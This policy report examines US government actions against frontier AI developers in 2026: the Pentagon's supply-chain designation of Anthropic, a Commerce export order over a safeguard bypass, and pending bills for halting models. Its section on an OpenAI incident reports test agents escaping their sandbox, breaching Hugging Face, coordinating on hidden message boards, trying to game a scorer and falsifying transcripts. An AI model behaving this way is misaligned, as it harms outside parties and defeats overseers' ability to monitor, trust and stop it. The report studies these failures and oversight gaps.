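Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can limit what those forces do, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier should not forbid a lawful military use, and if the law is too loose, Congress can tighten it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier the military depends on may keep control over lawful uses.

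The government also argued that commanders must know in advance whether a tool will work. In a four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation that the San Francisco court reviewed, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that in December the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If the December account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the charge of a veto, since an officer can hardly plan an attack that depends on a supplier's approval by phone.

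The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed this. But the argument does not explain why the housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for unrelated commercial work.

The evidence about reliability was weaker. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped its claim to the contrary. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. The government's remaining argument was that a future version might contain hidden changes, a risk that applies to any developer's models.

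### The company's case

Anthropic argued that it had offered its product on terms the customer could refuse, as suppliers ordinarily do. It said the government had gone far beyond refusing and had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI safety.

Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in his post, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel supplies from Anthropic shortly before calling it a danger, and Michael was still negotiating with the company after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. According to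 Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. It received no hearing before they took effect.

### Two statutes, two rulings

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that a contained financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing military procurement during a war. The court upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September.

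| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |
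| Position in early December 2026 | Designation set aside | Exclusion in force, rehearing requested |

Much of the difference depends on the last verb in each definition. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

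Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a software company could become a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's record shows it was concerned with other threats.

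The judges also disagreed about motive. Both courts treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected speech, but Katsas found that it had not caused the exclusion. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding while the Pentagon kept buying from it, and that the Pentagon broke with it only when it refused the contract term. Lin replied in effect that the restrictions were not new either, since they had been in the contract for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

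Each explanation fits part of what the government did. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not the government-wide ban or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from private customers. Those two measures were at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit's. Katsas's account is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint about the press, even as an explanation of the Pentagon's own actions.

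Section 4713 normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but Hegseth claimed an urgent need to act first. The majority accepted this and held that a later hearing was enough. Lin applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to the measures before her and found no such urgency. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could alter installed models. Her view is more convincing because the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which may have been sensible but left plenty of time for a hearing.

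Both statutes also require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over the cost and delay of reviewing every system that used Claude. That administrative concern is fair, but the same reasoning would justify the broadest available measure in almost any large organisation.

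The designation also lacked clear conditions for resumption. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company from punishment.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured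 the executive. The court had announced no decision by early December. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still use it.

### A private person's refusal

Anthropic defied a far stronger power partly for the sake of other people, such as Americans whom the government might watch. This looks a little like a lesser magistrate's stand, but the comparison, which is this report's own, gives the company little support. Anthropic holds no public office, so the sixteenth-century doctrine would allow it only a private person's refusal. No voter chose its directors, and no law makes it the guardian of Americans' privacy. It may decline to help with surveillance, but it has no authority to forbid the Pentagon from conducting it.

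Anthropic mostly stayed within that limit. It promised a smooth handover to another supplier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, and it took its complaint to courts it did not control. The sheriffs in *Printz* similarly declined to take part but obstructed nobody.

However, Anthropic also wanted to keep selling Claude while controlling part of what the buyer did with it. Such a condition is close to a plain refusal if the buyer can easily switch suppliers, but it starts to work as a veto if switching is hard. Hegseth weakened his charge by saying he had many other suppliers, though the military's continued use of Claude in wartime suggests that replacing it was harder than he implied.

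The state's dependence on what a developer makes gives the developer power but not authority, though a defender of Anthropic could argue that this dependence sets it apart from an ordinary private person. Anthropic did know better than the Pentagon how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserved weight as expert evidence. It had no similar advantage in judging how much surveillance Americans should accept.

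Another reply relies on Anthropic's charter as a public benefit corporation. The company said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" of its founding. Althusius gave guilds and other associations a recognised place in the realm, but he left resistance to the ephors. A corporate charter mainly settles what directors owe to the company and its stockholders. It can justify giving up a $200 million contract for the sake of the company's mission, but it cannot give the directors a public duty that the state never assigned them.

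### Conscience and public law

Isaac Barnes May, a fellow at Yale Law School, also reads the case as a private refusal and describes Anthropic as a kind of corporate conscientious objector. He argues that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act might protect the company. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a craft-store chain refuse, on religious grounds, to provide insurance for contraceptives. During the Vietnam War, the Court had accepted objectors whose beliefs were not conventionally religious. May also cites *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), in which a Jehovah's Witness had quit a factory job rather than make tank turrets.

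May admits that Anthropic objects only to some military uses, and might accept autonomous weapons once they were reliable. American courts gave little help to men who objected only to particular wars. May answers that the Act protects any sincere religious objection, even a selective one, but he understands why a company might not want to tell a court that its views on AI are a religion. His argument has since become harder to make, because *Hobby Lobby* concerned closely held companies and Anthropic now trades on Nasdaq. Thomas's case also differs from Anthropic's, because he left his job rather than offering to keep making turrets if he could choose how the army used the tanks.

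In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Gantt, a law student at Harvard, objects to that sort of condition. He agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the designation a brazen abuse of power, but he thinks elected representatives should decide what the military may do with AI. He argues that a new chief executive could quietly drop a contractual limit, that the company probably could not detect a breach on a classified network, and that a court would hesitate to enforce the contract against a president in wartime. He also fears that private limits make legislation less likely, because people who believe they are protected stop pressing for a law.

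Most of this is right, and Anthropic's own evidence that it could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude supports the point about enforcement. A contractual limit also binds only one supplier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Gantt's fear about legislation is more speculative. Congress passed no such law during the two years when Anthropic's limits were quietly in force, but it might not have passed one without them either. The public quarrel probably did more than silence would have to bring the question to legislators' attention. Anthropic has itself asked for public rules, most recently when a government order took two of its models offline in June. A supplier can reasonably keep its own limits until Congress acts, as long as it does not treat them as a substitute for law.

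### The constitution's rule for Claude

Anthropic asks its model to observe a similar line between refusing and obstructing. Its constitution for Claude, a public document describing the character and conduct the company trains for, allows the model to refuse to help with serious wrongdoing even if Anthropic gives the instruction. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude can act as a "conscientious objector" by objecting openly or refusing to take part, but it may not use "illegitimate means" such as deception, sabotage or resisting shutdown and retraining. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify whether a model's judgement is good enough to trust over human correction. The rule leaves Claude roughly where Beza left the private person, though this comparison too is this report's own. The rule would not have satisfied the Pentagon, which objected to refusal as well as to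 sabotage. The D.C. Circuit listed training on the constitution among the restrictions that Anthropic places on Claude, although the constitution is written for the company's general models and some specialised ones depart from it.

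## The order that took two Claude models offline, June 2026

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because it objected to the company's terms. Three months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, which the department considered dangerous. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

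### From a voluntary scheme to an order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on advanced AI and security. It tells several agencies to devise classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow them down in competing with China. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agencies had until 1 August to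 design the scheme, so it was not yet due when the first dispute arose.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had also approved the launch.

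Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but also sells its own AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that a 24-hour scramble followed.

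At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that, "until further notice", Anthropic get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

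### The staged return

Anthropic publicly objected but complied, and its engineers met officials almost every day. Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

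Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the bypass in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic still co-ordinated with the government afterwards over which other partners could have Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

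### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected a staggered launch, but not a limit of around 20 partners with the government approving each one. The White House cleared a general release after further tests, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the date as 9 July.

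No order required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to a voluntary testing agreement that the company signed in August 2024. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. The company had started working with officials before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of its co-operation. But by 26 June it had seen two Claude models go offline in one evening, which made a request from the same secretary harder to refuse than it would have been a month earlier.

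### How access became an export

American export law covers goods and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, normally announces new controls in public rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners worldwide.

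Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

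Neither provision fits the order well. Given what the models could do, the risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence was believable, but it does not explain a ban on Canadians. The 2018 Act sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies, with interagency review and public notice, and the House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not require one.

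Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national there has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents. If Anthropic gave the model's weights to a visiting Indian engineer in San Francisco, that would probably count as releasing technology, provided the weights were controlled. The Biden administration had issued a separate rule in January 2025 that put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it within months.

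An ordinary customer types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay on a server. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that this amounts to a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

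One possible reply from Commerce is that access can lead to possession through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

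The other reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that Commerce could treat the model's answers as the controlled technology. An answer that helps someone build a restricted hacking tool may be information "necessary" for developing it, and the customer certainly receives the answer. But as the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick's letter restricted whole models rather than kinds of answers. The letter named no controlled item that the answers would help to make. Rozenshtein recognised that a ban on all access would also depend on Anthropic's safeguards being unable to block the dangerous answers.

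On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government's authority to issue the order was plausible, and stronger than its authority to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Harvard essay, which came out after the letter was published, found the legal backing novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein's view is convincing for model weights, which he considered the clearest fit for export law. The essay has the better argument about customers' access, which was nearly all that the order affected in practice.

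### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials described Anthropic as reckless. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration then reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. A senior official similarly blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

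In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic described the order as an overreaction. The company said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. It also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that would unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

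Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce that too.

Both sides cite the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and pointed to the centre as the place where the government independently assesses risk. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both claims could be true, because strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials consider too high. However, the public has only each side's description of what the centre concluded.

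It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to act. Neither of its two statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the letter arrived. Freifeld's source said that the administration first contacted the company that same Friday, and Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down after the administration demanded it. If those reports are right, any refusal came within hours of the first complaint and may have been a request for evidence. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, thinks that the two accounts cannot both be true and that no public evidence shows which one is. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had used an earlier Mythos model to find and fix bugs in Firefox, so he had his own reasons to want access restored.

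### The order and the nine conditions

The order clearly met only one of the nine conditions for a justified halt listed at the start, that it come from the right office. No other public body had a better claim to decide, since export control is Commerce's job, the department has its own testers of frontier models, and its secretary answers to an elected president. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and two days before the letter Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power.

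Commerce was the right office to issue the order, but it probably had no *legal basis* for barring ordinary customers from using a hosted model. No court has ruled on the question.

The order failed the *evidence* condition, which requires facts that others can check. Lutnick published no finding and no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. Krikorian adds that the administration told its testing centre to stop publishing while the order was carried out. The government could have shown the details to the company in writing and to a judge in private, even if it had good reason to keep a working method of attack secret from the public. Outsiders cannot judge whether the undisclosed evidence was strong.

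*Necessity* depends partly on whether Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards, which is disputed. If officials asked and it declined, they had already tried the mildest measure. Several others remained, such as ordering a repair by a deadline or restricting only the model's work on security. Rasser proposes graduated responses of this kind, in which a narrow bypass would lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. Lutnick had no such range of options, because export law gave him little besides a licence requirement.

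Including Mythos 5 in the order is hard to defend as necessary. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards offered them nothing new. The ban also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. At the same time, the order was too narrow for the danger officials described. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American could have kept using the bypass, and R Street notes that nothing would have stopped an American from forwarding the answers abroad. Some halt may have been necessary, but it is hard to see why it had to take this form.

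On *proportion*, the public evidence weighs against the order but is not conclusive. In the formula given earlier, the value of a halt depends on e, the share of the harm that it averts. If other public models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, then e was close to zero for that particular danger. Krikorian cites tests by the British institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier Mythos model in three. The order hurt companies such as Legion and defenders who were using the models to repair software. But officials may have feared something worse than the flaws described in the report. If the bypass would have given access to abilities that only Mythos-class models had, eighteen days offline was a small loss by comparison.

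Anthropic got no hearing before the order. A working bypass in a public product could count as an emergency that justifies acting first, but a short call with Anthropic's engineers might have shown officials that other models had the same abilities. Anthropic could respond afterwards, in meetings where the two sides went through the evidence together. Those meetings served some of the purpose of a hearing, but Anthropic was negotiating with its products already offline and had no neutral person to persuade.

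No independent body reviewed the order. Lutnick imposed the restriction, decided whether Anthropic had done enough, and lifted it. Courts could in principle have heard a challenge, but the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and it is not enough to argue that the department weighed the evidence badly.

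*Impartiality* looks doubtful. The best comparison is GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale even though, by Anthropic's tests, it could find the same flaws. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But the administration was not lenient with OpenAI, since it also restricted GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had brought to officials before releasing it. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the process doesn't depend on it. The public facts show unequal treatment of two similar models, but they do not establish the motive.

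Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what conditions Anthropic had to meet to get one, and the House members had to ask which criteria he would use and who would decide. The eventual return was better than the letter had suggested. Perez regards it as a structured reopening, done in stages and tied to evidence, which laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. Like the fix to the 737 MAX, the new classifier addressed the reported fault itself.

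Anthropic also made promises that had little to do with the fault. It offered the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. It presented these as a continuation of existing work, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). When a regulator has not said in advance what would end a halt, it can ask for concessions unrelated to the danger, and a company losing customers every day has little reason to refuse. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the restrictions "should circumstances change".

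### The lawsuit and the threat of another letter

Legion had argued that the order went beyond every statute that could support it, and had invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, and Rasser considers the doctrine central to that decision, so the argument had some prospect of success. But Legion no longer needed the court's help once the models were back, and it voluntarily dropped the case, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic never sued over the order, so no judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

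The power therefore remains in place, untested. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, raised this concern when he sued, asking in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI. No second letter of this kind was publicly known by late July, but Kessler had already threatened one at the July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. That order disclaims any compulsory licence, but on Kessler's account a developer that skips the voluntary review may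 receive a letter requiring a licence.

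## The OpenAI incident and the bills for a power to halt, July 2026

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June because Congress had not given any agency a power designed to halt dangerous models. An accident at OpenAI the following month made the lack of one harder to ignore. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not discover the break-in for more than a week.

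### Who knew, and who stopped it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs of the incident to training runs for research models that the company never meant to release. Many of the agents in these runs were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw some forbidden internet access. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment and let the work continue.

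On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in software they shared. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its hacking tests. The people leading the response did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed a security fault without realising that it was also evidence about how the models behaved. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

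Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems and announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, after agents turned back to the company's internal network, and staff began stopping the tests that day. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It later locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training.

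The OpenAI staff who saw the warning signs in May worked in a different part of the company from those who ran the response in July. No outside overseer had a role in stopping the agents. OpenAI (2026) reported that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review afterwards, but the committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, and OpenAI was never going to release this model.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity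 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt guards against the kind of delay that occurred in May, but OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

### What outsiders could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. After six days of work at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part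 anyway, while OpenAI reports that others refused.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, though only on a small scale. An overseer who uses a system's own records to decide whether to halt it may therefore be using evidence that the system has altered.

The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI also set the scope of their work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's handling of the affair. The outside investigation can therefore largely confirm what the agents did in July, but the account of who noticed what in May comes only from OpenAI. METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations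 of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The report draws on both companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, so it is not a separate check on the facts. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that several layers of protection failed at once, including monitoring and response. The panel warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors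 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety partly as a shared security problem, because a failure at one company could spread across borders.

### Two bills on one day

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal official halt a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill taken from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The table compares the emergency powers in the two bills (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, *AI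 Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Secretary of commerce, after consulting an under secretary for AI security | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Firms covered | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Those that offer models built with over $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them |
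| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding with facts and reasons for a final one | The secretary's determination, with no stated standard of proof |
| Hearing | Beforehand, unless the danger is too close; another on request, with a decision within 30 days | None beforehand; the firm has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has five days to decide |
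| Duration | Up to 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable on new findings | No limit |
| Resumption | The order states the criteria, and the secretary must lift it once the firm meets them or the imminent risk has passed | No terms |
| Court review | Final orders only, apart from constitutional claims | Any order, if the firm applies within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

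The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. If a model poses such a risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, or only certain uses of it, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

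The Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a proportionate response only after a covered incident, which need not be harmful. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill's examples of responses include stopping the model from running, cutting off users, and shutting the model down. The regulations could add milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. Firms would have to maintain the technical means to carry out such orders. The bill does not mention training.

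Lieu presented the Kill Switch Act as an answer to the OpenAI incident, but it might not have covered that incident. The bill's definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the drafters assumed that a test's effects would stay within the test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exception for testing.

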